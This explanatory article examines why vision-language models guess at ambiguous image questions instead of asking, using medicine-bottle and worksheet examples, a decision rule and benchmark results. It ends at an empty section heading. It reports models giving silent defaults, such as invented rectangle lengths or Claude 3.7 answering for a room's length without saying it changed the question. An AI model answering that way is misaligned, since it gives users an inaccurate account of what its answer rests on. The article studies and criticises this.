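# Why vision-language models answer ambiguous questions instead of asking for clarification

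## What makes an image and a question ambiguous

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to caption photos, read documents and answer questions about what is in front of a camera, often through phone apps or smart glasses. Some of those questions have more than one possible answer. Suppose a user photographs three pill bottles with legible labels and asks, "What is the medicine?" Only the user knows which bottle they mean, so the model could name one drug, name all three, or ask for clarification. Chen, Tseng and colleagues give this example in *Acknowledging Focus Ambiguity in Visual Questions*. They built a dataset of such questions and warn that a wrong guess can do serious harm.

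An input is ambiguous when the answer depends on which of two or more readings the user meant, or on a fact that the image and question omit. If a user asks what drug is in the bottle and the image shows three bottles, all containing aspirin, it does not matter which one the user meant.

### How a VLM turns a picture into a reply

Most VLMs have three parts. A vision encoder cuts the image into small squares, for example 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each square into a list of numbers (Vo, 2026, *From Pixels to Prompts*). A small network called the connector converts those lists into the format the language model uses for tokens (words or pieces of words). The language model then processes the converted squares and the user's question as one sequence. In a system built by Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026, *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*), the encoder has about 400 million parameters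 (adjustable numbers), the connector 50 million and the language model 743 billion.

The language model writes its reply one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the image, the question and what it has written so far:

p(reply | image, question) = p(t₁ | image, question) × p(t₂ | image, question, t₁) × …

For the three bottles, the model might assign illustrative probabilities of 40% to the first drug's name, 30% to the second and 20% to the third, with the rest spread over other openings such as "Which". It then picks a token and continues from there. It can do this even when the evidence doesn't favour one bottle. "Which bottle do you mean?" is also a string of tokens, and training determines how likely the model is to produce it.

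A VLM can also often produce a plausible answer without using the image, by relying on patterns its language model learned in training. Lee and colleagues tested their system on MMMU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam built around images. It got 56.8% right with the images and 42.3% without them, where random guessing would get 12.2%.

Pretraining on very large collections of images and text gives the model most of its knowledge, and later training shapes how it replies. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes three stages of this later training for Qwen3-VL, a family of open VLMs. The model first imitates about 1.2 million example exchanges. It then learns from the outputs of a stronger model. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies, a scorer grades them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. Rules or programs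 grade tasks that have a checkable answer. For open-ended questions, other models grade the reply against a reference answer, and the aim is to match human preferences for helpfulness, accuracy and style. Some developers collect those preferences directly by having people choose between pairs of replies.

In this scheme, asking the user a clarifying question helps the model only if the scorer gives credit for it. The training data may also give the model little practice at asking. When the Qwen Team prepared its example exchanges, it removed queries whose answers were hard to verify and reworded ambiguous ones to make them clearer. That was sensible, but it presumably left the model with few ambiguous questions to learn from.

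Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, trained a text-only model, Qwen3-8B, on complete problems and rewarded only correct final answers. Its accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 83.7% to 93.9%. On problems with a missing premise, its score for asking, answering conditionally or abstaining fell from 22.8 to 8.7. The experiment used no images, so the size of the drop may not carry over to VLMs, but VLMs are also trained with this kind of reward.

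### Four sources of ambiguity

**Several possible referents.** Referential ambiguity occurs when more than one thing in the image fits the words of the question, as with the pill bottles. In *IRIS* (2026), a study whose participants wrote their own questions about photos, two people asked about a mug when two mugs were in view. Chen and colleagues manually reviewed 265 ambiguous questions to find out why they were ambiguous. In 61.5% of them, the image contained several things of the same kind, such as two mirrors. In another 31%, the things were of different kinds and the wording was too vague to choose between them, as in "What is this?" Questions from blind users were mostly in this second group, probably because the asker may not know what else is in the frame.

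A blocked or blurred view can make a question ambiguous even when it is clear which object the user means. Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018), in *VizWiz Grand Challenge*, collected photos and spoken questions from blind people. One person asked, "What type of pills are these?", and sighted reviewers agreed on the answer "unsuitable image". When a smeared label could read either 5 mg or 50 mg, a second photo would usually show which is correct.

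**Context outside the picture.** Even when the image is sharp and the question precise, the answer can depend on information that is not in the image. In *CODIS*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2024) ask whether a photo of falling leaves was taken in the first or second half of the year. The answer depends on the location, because autumn falls in the first half of the year in Australia and the second half in America. Their other examples depend on when something happened, local customs, how the people in the photo are related, or properties that can't be seen, such as temperature. In *Clarify or Answer*, Cao, Wen and Wang (2026) stress that the image and the question can each be clear alone, and that the ambiguity appears only when they are combined. Such cases are hard to find. Luo and colleagues report that many of the images they considered looked ambiguous at first but turned out, on closer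 inspection, to contain the answer.

**A missing condition in a problem.** A worksheet shows a rectangle with sides in the ratio 3:2, and the question is what its area is. The sides are 3k and 2k for some length k, so the area is 6k². The length k is a hidden variable, meaning a fact that the answer depends on but that neither the image nor the question supplies. *Can Large Multimodal Models Actively Recognize Faulty Inputs?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts such problems in a category called "lacking condition", which also includes problems whose text omits a number that the image shows. A model can answer those by reading the number from the image.

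### False premises, unanswerable questions and hard ones

Three other kinds of input also tend to produce bad answers, and researchers often group them with ambiguity.

A question with a false premise presupposes something that the image contradicts. A common example is "What color is the horse?" for a photo with no horse in it. Davis (2021), in *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts*, argues that the reply should deny the premise and, ideally, clear up whatever confused the asker. Asking "Which horse?" would make things worse. Yang and colleagues group false, contradictory and missing premises as "false premises", so an overall score on their test mixes the ability to notice that the user is wrong with the ability to notice that the user has left something out.

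Some questions can't be answered from the photo alone, and the asker has nothing to add. Davis gives the example of asking whether the woman in the centre of a picnic photo has perfect pitch. A better camera angle would not help. Asking for clarification is pointless because the question has only one reading, and the honest reply is that the photo cannot show the answer. Davis concedes that this depends on who is in the conversation, since a friend of the woman might know. An input is ambiguous in the useful sense when someone in the conversation has the missing information or can get it.

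Other questions have one answer that is visible in the image, but the model fails to work it out. *Why Does a Visual Question Have Different Answers?* (Bhattacharya, Li and Gurari, 2019) gives the examples of counting the sheep in a crowded field and telling whether a rash comes from insect bites. A stronger model or a human expert could answer these from the same photo, but neither could tell which pill bottle the user meant.

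The medicine cabinet can supply an example of each.

| Kind of input | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Several referents | Three legible bottles: "What is the medicine?" | The user points to one |
| Blocked view | One bottle with a thumb over the name | Another photo |
| Outside context | One legible bottle: "Can I take another one now?" | The time of the last dose |
| Missing condition | A dosing chart in milligrams per kilogram: "How much should the child get?" | The child's weight |
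| False premise | Only pill bottles in view: "What flavour is the cough syrup?" | Nothing; there is no syrup |
| Unanswerable | One bottle: "Will these pills work for me?" | Nothing that anyone has yet |
| Merely hard | One bottle with tiny, curved print | A more capable model |

### Unsupported answers and hallucinations

An unsupported answer is a definite answer that the image and question do not justify. Suppose a photo shows three bottles labelled ibuprofen, amoxicillin and metformin, and the model replies, "The medicine is amoxicillin." The model read that label correctly but had no basis for choosing that bottle over the other two.

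A hallucination is a different failure, in which the model reports something that the image does not contain, such as a fourth bottle. The two failures can occur together, as when a model reads a definite drug name off a label too blurred to read. But a model can also handle ambiguity badly while almost never hallucinating. *AQuA* (Jang and Kim, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on 3,600 questions, divided equally between clear ones and three grades of ambiguity. A second model judged 98.4% of GPT-5's replies faithful to the image, so a test that looked only for hallucinations would have given it a nearly perfect score. In the two most ambiguous grades, the correct response was to list the two or three candidates or to ask which one the user meant. GPT-5 responded correctly in 0.3% and 0.8% of these cases, or about ten questions out of 1,800.

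Usage varies. Tong and colleagues use "silent hallucination" for cases where a model makes up a missing number and calculates with it. The resulting answer is also unsupported, though the model may have understood every word of the problem.

A lucky guess is also unsupported, because support depends on the information the model had when it answered. If the user did mean the amoxicillin, the reply was correct, but a model that picks at random among three bottles will also be correct a third of the time.

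Answering without asking is often justified. Jang and Kim show a photo dominated by a hot dog with the question "What toppings are on this?" "This" could refer to anything in the frame, but only the hot dog has toppings. For 48 of 50 questions where one object clearly stood out, human annotators agreed that the model should simply answer. Similarly, if the user is holding one pill bottle and the other two are blurred on a shelf behind it, "the medicine" is the one in the user's hand.

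### Early history: one question, one answer

Visual question answering systems gave one answer per question before today's VLMs existed. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, set the pattern for the field with a dataset of about 760,000 questions. They told question writers to stump a "smart robot" with questions that "any human can easily answer" from the image. Ten other people then answered each question in "a brief phrase", and 89% of the answers were a single word. A system's score on a question was the number of people who had given the same exact answer, divided by three and capped at one.

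That rule favors guessing. If ten people looked at the three pill bottles and split four, three and three over the drug names, any of the three names would get full marks. "Which one?" would get no marks unless some of the ten had ignored their instructions and written that.

A phone app released in 2011 let blind users send a photo and a spoken question to remote helpers. When Gurari and colleagues turned 31,173 of these questions into a dataset, reviewers judged about 28% unanswerable from the photo. The users could not see what they had captured, so nobody had filtered out the unanswerable questions in advance.

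A year later, Bhattacharya and colleagues asked crowd workers to select the reasons why people had given different answers to about 45,000 questions. Ambiguity was the most common reason, at 81.3%. That figure probably overstates the problem, because workers usually selected ambiguity together with synonyms or differences in detail ("plane" and "Boeing"), which do little harm. Even so, the finding challenged what the paper calls the field's prevailing assumption, that the goal is to "return a single answer".

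Davis pointed out in 2021 that a system trained only on answerable questions will always output an answer, because answering was correct in every example it learned from. Systems of that period often chose from a fixed list of answers, so they could not ask a question. A current VLM can write any sentence, including "Which bottle?", so the old datasets cannot fully explain why it answers instead of asking.

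## The responses open to a model and when each is right

Suppose a parent photographs two bottles of children's medicine, one of ibuprofen and one of paracetamol, and asks, "How much of this should I give her?" Each label gives a dose per kilogram of body weight, but the parent hasn't said which bottle they mean or how much the child weighs. A model could respond in at least six ways.

The model could infer the likely reading and answer. If the ibuprofen is open beside a measuring spoon, the parent probably means that one. A right guess requires no extra effort from the user, but they may not notice a wrong one. The model can make a wrong guess easier to catch by naming the bottle it assumed.

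The model could list the possible readings of the question and give the dosing rule for each bottle. The parent then picks the one that applies, without a second exchange. Two bottles add only a sentence, but a full medicine cabinet could take a page, and a long list is especially tedious for someone listening to the reply. The child's weight would also still be unknown.

A model can give a conditional answer when it doesn't have the child's weight: "Half a millilitre per kilogram, so 6 ml if she weighs 12 kg." This works well for numbers, because one formula covers every case. The parent still has to know the weight and do the arithmetic, and the model still has to identify which bottle they mean.

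The model could also ask, "Which bottle, and how much does she weigh?" The answer can settle both points, but the parent has to reply before getting a dose. If glare hides the dosing line, the model should ask for a better view. Another photo of the bottles can be hard for a blind user to take, and it won't show the child's weight.

Finally, the model could abstain and say that it can't tell. That avoids a wrong dose, but the parent still has no answer and may not know what to do next.

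OpenAI (2025) discusses a similar case in its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. A user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. OpenAI counts both guessing ibuprofen and replying only "I can't answer that" as violations. In the approved reply, the model explains that the label is hard to read and asks for the name of the medication.

The same document discourages unnecessary questions. If a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the model should answer for Rochester, New York, and mention that the user may have meant another Rochester. If a user asks who is on the roster of the Giants, and the context doesn't indicate which team, the model should ask which of three teams they mean. OpenAI doesn't explain why the two cases differ, but presumably Rochester, New York, is a much more likely guess than any one of the teams.

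### A rule for asking or answering

Let a right answer be worth 1 to the user and a wrong one −L, where L is the harm it does. Asking costs the user c, so a question followed by a right answer is worth 1 − c. This supposes that the reply settles the matter. If the model's best guess at the reading is right with probability p, answering immediately is worth, on average,

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−L) = p − (1 − p)L

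Asking is better when 1 − c is larger than this, which rearranges to

c < (1 − p)(1 + L)

The right-hand side is the chance of guessing wrong multiplied by the loss from a wrong guess, which is the 1 that the user would have gained from a correct answer plus the harm L. Decision theorists call this quantity the expected value of perfect information, or expected regret.

If two referents are equally likely, p = 0.5. When a wrong answer is useless but harmless (L = 0), answering is worth 0.5, and asking is better if its penalty is below 0.5. When a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good (L = 3), answering is worth 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, and asking is better if its penalty is below 2. The inequality omits abstaining, however. If abstaining is worth 0, then in the L = 3 case it beats both answering and asking once the penalty for asking exceeds 1.

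Now suppose the user is holding one bottle and the other is on a shelf behind it, so p = 0.95. Asking is better only if its penalty is below 0.05 when L = 0, or below 0.2 when L = 3. A question with a penalty of 0.1 would therefore waste the user's time in the harmless case but be worth asking in the harmful one, even at 95% confidence.

Listing the possible answers can be scored the same way. If d is the user's effort in reading them all, a complete and correct list is worth 1 − d, so listing is better than asking when d is less than c.

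People seem to make roughly this trade-off. In *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026), 125 people chose replies to questions such as a bar customer's "What drinks do you have?" When there were eight options rather than four, participants more often asked what the customer wanted and less often listed everything.

In a second experiment, about 120 people rated how likely they were to ask or act when someone told them to do something, such as getting a pot from a kitchen cabinet. They were much more inclined to ask with two cabinets than with one, and slightly more inclined when a mistake would be serious, such as breaking down the wrong door. Adding a third option didn't change how inclined they were to ask, although it should have, because it lowers p from a half to a third. It did make them less willing to act directly.

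### What the rule leaves out

Some users can't reply to a clarifying question. In another of OpenAI's examples, a developer sends code for translation into JavaScript and tells the model to output only code. Asking which environment the code will run in counts as a violation, presumably because the output may go straight to a program. In the approved reply, the model assumes one environment and states that assumption in a code comment.

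Other users could reply but may not bother. If the user replies with probability r, and the model otherwise falls back on its best guess, asking is better when

c < r(1 − p)(1 + L)

With two equally likely referents and L = 0, a 20% chance of a reply (r = 0.2) lowers the limit from 0.5 to 0.1. A model usually won't know r. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes training an assistant with simulated users whose willingness to answer is limited and hidden from the assistant.

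A user's reply may also fail to resolve the ambiguity. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) requires a clarification to determine a single answer and keep the meaning of the original question. "The one on the left" identifies the bottle but doesn't determine the child's dose, so the model would also need the child's weight.

The rule also assumes that a wrong answer ends the conversation. If the user can instead correct the model with effort k and then get the right answer, a wrong guess loses only k, so asking is better when c < (1 − p)k. If correcting the model takes as much effort as answering its question, asking first is never better.

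Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built a system called REVOIR that makes this comparison. It simulates how the user might respond to a question or a first attempt, estimates the value of each, and picks the better one. On ambiguous text questions, when simulated users could correct its answers, REVOIR asked less than the other methods and needed fewer clarifications in total, counting corrections.

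Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested REVOIR on cooking tasks in a simulated household. With some example users to learn from, it satisfied 56–59% of the user's hidden preferences, about six percentage points more than an assistant that always asked. Because language models or other simulators played the users, these tests don't show how much questioning real people will put up with.

Corrections help only if the user can spot the mistake in time. Someone who asks about the blue mug will notice if the model describes the red one. A blind user who asks what is in a bottle may not notice a wrong answer, and a parent who asks how much medicine to give may notice only after giving the dose.

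The model also has to estimate p. If it is 95% sure of a reading that has only a 50% chance of being right, following the rule will lead it to answer in some cases where it should ask.

### AQuA: matching the response to the ambiguity

AQuA, the test on which GPT-5 almost never listed candidates or asked, assigns one correct response to each of four levels of ambiguity.

| Level | What the image shows | Example question | Correct response |
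|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The question names its target clearly | "What food is on the baking tray?" | Answer |
| 1 | One object stands out | "How many pillows are on it?" (one large bed) | Say what "it" is, then answer |
| 2 | Two or three candidates | "What is on this plate?" (two plates) | Describe each |
| 3 | Many candidates | "What color is this skier's jacket?" (a crowd of skiers) | Ask which one |

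For the ambiguous levels, Jang and Kim selected photos by counting the prominent objects in each, judging prominence by an object's size and its distance from the centre of the image. GPT-5 wrote the questions and sample answers. Two people approved each test item. A separate set of the same size served as training data.

A second model, GPT-5-mini, then judged which kind of response each reply was. These are the percentages of replies that matched the level:

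| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.0 | 5.2 | 4.4 | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 99.6 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| InternVL3-78B | 96.0 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 97.1 | 0.1 | 33.3 | 0.8 |
| InternVL3-2B | 96.0 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, tuned | 99.6 | 77.0 | 82.2 | 86.3 |
| InternVL3-2B, tuned | 98.8 | 80.0 | 59.7 | 78.0 |

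The Level 1 scores understate performance because the judge ignored the question and looked only at the form of the reply. Most users would be happy with "There are two pillows", but it counts as a Level 0 reply, and therefore a miss, because it doesn't say that "it" means the bed.

The low scores at Levels 2 and 3 are more serious, because a direct answer at those levels picks one candidate without good reason. The small Qwen model was the only untuned model that did better at Level 2, but it tends to say that something "could be A, B, or C" whenever it is unsure, whatever the level.

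Describing the four strategies in the prompt helped unevenly. GPT-5 rose to 59.0% at Level 1 but reached only 4.8% at Level 3, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B reached 46.1% at Level 3.

Jang and Kim got much larger gains by training two small models. They first trained the models to imitate the sample answers, then used reinforcement learning on 60 questions, with a reward of 1 for the right strategy, 0.7 for the right strategy with a factual error, and 0 for anything else. For the Qwen model, this second stage raised the Level 2 score from 61.3% to 82.2% but lowered Level 1 from 92.2% to 77.0%. Both tuned models were slightly more faithful to the image than the untuned versions.

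These gains show that small models can learn to choose between responses, but the test probably flatters them. GPT-5-mini gave the rewards in training and also graded the test, so the models may have learned the phrasing it favours. (Its verdicts do seem sound by the test's own definitions: people who checked 400 of them disagreed with six.)

The wording of a question also partly reveals its level. The instructions for writing Level 0 questions, the clear ones, banned words such as "this" and "it", while the instructions for the other levels required them. A model could therefore separate the clear questions from the rest without looking at the image, though it would still need the image to tell Levels 1, 2 and 3 apart. The tuned models scored about as well on photos from a different collection, but the questions about those photos were produced by the same procedure.

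People don't always agree with AQuA's labels either. Jang and Kim had three annotators choose a strategy for each of 200 test questions, and the majority matched the label in only 32 of 50 cases at each of Levels 2 and 3. Some of the disagreement came from images with three or four candidates, where listing and asking take about the same effort. If a model lists four plates when the label calls for a question, that is at most a minor error.

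Jang and Kim tested whether clarification works by having GPT-5 write one hint for each of 100 Level 3 questions, such as that "this person" is the one holding the red umbrella. With the hint, the tuned Qwen model answered 80% correctly and the tuned InternVL model 73%, so one exchange was usually enough. The remaining errors presumably came from misreading the image even when the target was clear. Jang and Kim give no score for the same questions without the hint, so the size of the benefit is unknown, and real users may give vaguer hints than GPT-5 did.

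These errors also lower the limit on c. If a model with the right reading answers correctly only a fraction q of the time, and a wrong reading always gives a wrong answer, the limit becomes q(1 − p)(1 + L). For two equally likely referents with L = 0, a q of 0.8 lowers the limit from 0.5 to 0.4.

### When the scene settles the question

A model trained to ask for clarification might ask even when a closer look at the image would resolve the ambiguity. For *VAGUE*, Nam, Ahn and colleagues (2024) collected 1,677 scenes in which the image clarifies an ambiguous remark. For example, "This is a disaster!" could be a request for help with cleaning or for reassurance, and the state of the room may show which. About two thirds of the scenes come from films and online clips, and the rest from cameras people wore in daily life. GPT-4o drafted the remarks, and people rated and filtered them.

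For each remark, the model chose among four interpretations. One was right, one took the remark literally, one fitted a different scene, and one involved an object missing from the image. On a sample of 400, people chose correctly 94% of the time. Qwen2.5-VL-72B got about 30% right on the film scenes without the image, compared with 25% for random guessing, and 74% with it. The images supplied the missing information, and most people would not have needed to ask.

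The models were less reliable. The best, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, scored 72.3% on the 400-item sample, and over half of its errors were literal readings. If p is about 0.72 and mistakes are harmless, then under the rule, asking is better when the penalty for a question is below 0.28. A weak model may therefore be right to ask about something a person could see for themselves, although the user then has to answer a question because the model understands the scene poorly.

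VAGUE can't show whether models ask for clarification too often, because asking was not one of the options. The models it tested are also old, and current ones may do better.

### Grice's objection to asking too much

The philosopher Paul Grice (1975) argued in *Logic and Conversation* that people in conversation expect each other to cooperate. His maxims of quantity tell speakers to give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more. If someone mending a car needs four screws, they expect their helper to hand them four, "rather than two or six". By this standard, a model gives too much information if it lists six readings when the user obviously meant one, and it gives none of the information required if it asks about something the context has already settled.

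Grice had doubts about the second half of the maxim, since saying too much might just waste time. But he noted that extra information can also confuse people by raising side issues, or mislead them into thinking it has a point. A needless question can mislead people in the same way. If only one bottle is in view and the model asks, "Which bottle?", a blind user may conclude that there is another on the table.

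*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) reports that people seldom asked for clarification when language was ambiguous, and that most of the ambiguity seemed deliberate, to keep the conversation efficient. When they did ask, it was often after acting, to check that they had done the right thing. The study did not measure whether more questions would have helped.

The objection is strongest when one reading is much likelier than the others and a mistake would do little harm or be easy to correct. It is much weaker when the readings are about equally likely and a mistake could do harm. Another of Grice's maxims applies in that case: "Do not say that for which you lack adequate evidence." He recognised that the two maxims can conflict. In his example, someone planning a trip through France asks where a friend lives, and the other person replies, "Somewhere in the South of France."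 The answer is less specific than the traveller needs, but the traveller can infer that the speaker doesn't know which town the friend lives in.

The answer "It could be either bottle" also shows the parent that the photo doesn't settle the question. If the model names one dose without marking it as a guess, the parent will reasonably assume it had grounds for choosing that bottle.

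## Silent defaults, stated assumptions and hidden variables

Guessing which medicine the parent is asking about and guessing a missing number both fit one formula:

y = f(image, question, z)

Here y is the answer, and f is the process that produces it, such as reading a label or calculating an area. The hidden variable z can be a number, such as a child's weight, or a choice, such as which bottle the parent means. The image and the question rule out some values of z and leave others open. The input is ambiguous if two of the open values give different answers.

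For the worksheet rectangle with sides in the ratio 3:2, let L be the longer side. The shorter side is 2L/3, so the area is

y = L × 2L/3 = 2L²/3

If the longer side is 3 cm, the area is 6 cm², and if it is 6 cm, the area is 24 cm². Nothing on the worksheet limits L, so the area could be any positive number.

The rectangle problem comes from Yang and colleagues, who used it to show a language model how to write problems with a missing condition. They deleted the length, 3 cm, from the original problem. A reply of "6 cm²" matches the original answer, but only because the model happened to treat the ratio 3:2 as lengths of 3 cm and 2 cm.

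Whether L matters depends on the question. If the worksheet asked for the angle between the diagonal and the longer side, the tangent would be (2L/3)/L = 2/3 and the angle about 33.7° for any L. A model could assume sides of 3 cm and 2 cm and still be right about every rectangle of that shape. Mathematicians call this an assumption "without loss of generality". If the question is about area, the same assumption gives an answer that is right for only one of the infinitely many possible sizes.

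### Five replies to one worksheet

| Kind of reply | Example | What the user can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Silent default | "The area is 6 cm²." | That a length is missing, which length the model used, and that the area depends on it |
| Silent default posing as a fact | "The sides are 3 cm and 2 cm, so the area is 6 cm²." | That the model made up the lengths |
| Stated assumption | "For simplicity, assume the sides are 3 cm and 2 cm. The area is 6 cm²." | How the area would change with a different length |
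| Conditional answer | "If the longer side is L, the area is 2L²/3. That is 6 cm² for a 3 cm side and 24 cm² for a 6 cm side." | Which area applies, until they find L |
| Clarification question | "How long is one of the sides?" | Any result, until they reply |

In terms of the formula, a silent default gives the value of f at a chosen point, z₀, without stating z₀. A stated assumption gives both that value and z₀. A conditional answer gives f itself, so users can put in their own value of z.

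The second reply mentions the lengths but is still a silent default, because it presents the model's choice as if it came from the worksheet. The worksheet gives no lengths, so a student who trusts the reply without checking will copy down ones the model chose.

A user can sometimes work out a silent default from the answer. If the area is y = 2L²/3, where L is the longer side, then L = √(3y/2), so an area of 6 cm² implies a longer side of 3 cm. But the user would first have to suspect that something was missing, and someone who could do this algebra would probably not need help with the area. With two hidden variables, working backwards may be impossible. A dose of 6 ml could be for a 12 kg child taking 0.5 ml per kilogram or a 15 kg child taking 0.4 ml per kilogram.

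The phrase "for simplicity" is also misleading here. It suggests that the assumption only makes the arithmetic easier, as rounding does, but the answer can't be calculated without it. "The worksheet gives no length, so I'll use 3 cm" is about as short and shows the user what is missing.

If z has only a few possible values, the model can list the answer for each. In another of Yang and colleagues' examples, seven balls are in groups of three and four, one group is removed, and the question is how many remain. The full answer is "four if you removed the group of three, three if you removed the group of four", which is hardly longer than a guess.

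### When a stated assumption is good enough

A stated assumption lets the user check and correct the answer if it meets four conditions:

1. The model names the value and makes clear that it chose it.
2. The reply shows how the result depends on that value.
3. The assumption stays with the final answer, so that someone who reads or copies only the last line still gets it.
4. The user can change it, which means knowing what to supply and having a chance to supply it before acting on the answer.

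The reply "For simplicity, assume the sides are 3 cm and 2 cm" meets the first condition but fails the second. It also fails the third if the model ends with "Final answer: 6 cm²", as models often do on mathematics problems. A better reply would be "The worksheet gives no length. If the longer side is 3 cm, the area is 6 cm², and doubling that length would quadruple the area. What is the real length?"

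*Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) prints five models' replies to a similar text-only question. Someone says their living room is 6 metres long and asks how many 60 cm tiles they need in total. The hidden variable is the width. Ten tiles fit along the length, so the room needs ten tiles for every 60 cm of width, counting any partial row as a whole one.

OpenAI's o3-mini asked for the width. The other four gave numbers, and only one of those replies meets all four conditions:

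| Model | Answer | Names its choice | Shows the effect | Keeps it with the answer | Lets the user change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 if the room is 6 m wide, 50 if it is 3 m | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3 | 100 | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Claude 3.7 | 10 | No | No | Partly | No |

Qwen3 explained that it was assuming a square room, then gave only "100" as its final answer. DeepSeek R1 noted that the width was missing, assumed that the user only wanted to know how many tiles fit along the length, and ended with "10". Both replies mention the width, so an attentive user would know what to add. Claude 3.7 answered for the length instead of the total without pointing out the change, although its last sentence says that the ten tiles cover the length.

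Ten tiles would be enough only if the room were at most 60 cm wide, which is narrower than most corridors. A model's assumption about what the user meant can be less plausible than any reasonable guess at the missing number.

Huang and colleagues write that only o3-mini asked for information, but Gemini's printed reply also asks for the width, after giving two examples. That reply may be the most useful of the five for this user, because the examples show how much the width matters.

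### The defence that experts assume defaults

Experts often make assumptions without stating them. A physics teacher who sees a drawing of a dropped ball and the question "How far does it fall in two seconds?" will use 9.8 m/s² for gravity and ignore air resistance. The teacher has no reason to ask which planet the ball is on. One defence of silent defaults is that if models learned from experts to fill gaps with sensible values, they should be free to do so.

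Using a default value is defensible when the value is conventional and other plausible values would barely change the result. A ball dropped from rest falls ½ × 9.8 × 2² = 19.6 m in 2 seconds if gravity is taken as 9.8 m/s², and 19.62 m if it is taken as 9.81 m/s², a difference of 0.1%. A default is also defensible when the user doesn't care which value the model picks, as when a programmer says to follow standard practice.

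A silent default can fail because there is no conventional value, as with the rectangle, or because there are two. A pint of cream in a recipe means 568 ml in Britain and 473 ml in the United States. A default can also fail when the picture shows that the convention doesn't apply. If an astronaut on the Moon drops the ball, it falls about 3.2 m in two seconds.

Models also cite conventions that don't exist. Qwen3 assumed the living room was square and described this as a common assumption when a problem gives only one dimension. Many living rooms aren't square, and a room 4 m wide would need seven rows of tiles, or 70 tiles instead of 100.

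In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) give examples of defaults that worked and defaults that failed. In text-only tests, they removed details from research questions and gave the original and edited questions to AI agents that search the web and write long reports. Another model scored each report from 0 to 1 on how well it covered the original question.

One question was about how the drug methotrexate works in moderate-to-severe eczema. Without the words "moderate-to-severe", the agent's report still scored 1.0 because it covered severe cases. Another question was about using inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, after tonsil surgery. Without the mention of surgery, the agent wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

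Across the whole study, scores fell when details were missing. The agents' reports answered a slightly different question from the one the user had asked, but their citations supported their claims about as well as before.

In three of four conditions, reports whose agents had stated an assumption lost more quality than reports whose agents had shown no sign of noticing the gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents notice mainly the serious gaps, and that the others are mild enough to guess correctly. That seems plausible, so the comparison can't show that stating assumptions does harm, although stating a wrong default doesn't correct it.

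Experts also state the assumptions behind a result. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) tests whether LLMs do this when predicting risk in child welfare, healthcare and employment. The models had to predict what would happen to people without an intervention, and the prompt told them to learn only from people who hadn't received one. This method gives the right answer only under certain assumptions, which an analyst would be expected to state. For example, among people with the same recorded characteristics, those who received the intervention must not have been at higher risk to begin with.

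Among responses that used the right procedure, an initial set of models named at least one such assumption in 13 of 534 cases (2.4%), and a newer set did so in 95 of 450 (21.1%). Much of the gain came from Claude Opus 5.5, which named an assumption in 29 of 30 responses to the child-welfare task, compared with 25 of 120 for the other newer models. These assumptions are conditions for a method to be valid, so they differ somewhat from a missing length, but leaving them out likewise hides from the user what the answer depends on.

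### Evidence from problems with a missing condition

Yang and colleagues tested ten VLMs in August 2025 on mathematics problems with images. GPT-4o rewrote problems from two existing collections to introduce seven kinds of flaw, with 300 problems for each, and people reviewed the rewritten problems. Each model received every flawed problem twice, once on its own and once with an instruction to check the premises for errors. OpenAI's o3 judged whether each reply pointed out the flaw.

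For problems with a missing condition, these are the percentages of replies that did:

| Model | No instruction | Told to check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.7 | 45.7 |
| Grok 3 | 14.3 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4o | 4.3 | 48.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.7 | 33.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 2.3 | 8.0 |
| Average of all ten models | 6.0 | 37.8 |

The instruction helped every model, so the models were able to detect the gap in many of the problems they had failed. Results were similar for problems with an unclear reference, such as the one about the balls, where the averages were 6.7% and 39.9%.

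The other 94% of replies to problems with a missing condition may not all have been silent defaults. The judge had to check whether the reply mentioned an "inconsistency, contradiction, or conflict between information sources". A rectangle problem that doesn't give the length contains no contradiction, so the judge could have failed a model that answered "2L²/3", which is a complete and honest reply, or one that wrote "assume the sides are 3 cm and 2 cm". Every problem in the test was also flawed, so the test can't show how often the instruction made models complain about sound ones.

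In a newer test, *MMPCBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), 14 VLMs were given 3,146 flawed inputs and pointed out the flaw in 33.2% of them on average. GPT-5.1 did so in 31.7% and the Qwen3-VL models in 53% to 60%. The flaws included missing images and images unrelated to the question, which are easier to spot than a missing length, so the difference between the earlier 6% and this 33% doesn't measure progress.

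In that test, a model that silently fixed a flaw got no credit, but one that pointed out the flaw and then answered correctly under explicit assumptions could get full marks. When GPT-5.1 pointed out a flaw, it averaged 1.95 out of 2 for its response to the flaw. Its main shortcoming was that it usually didn't mention the flaw.

### What text and code tests add

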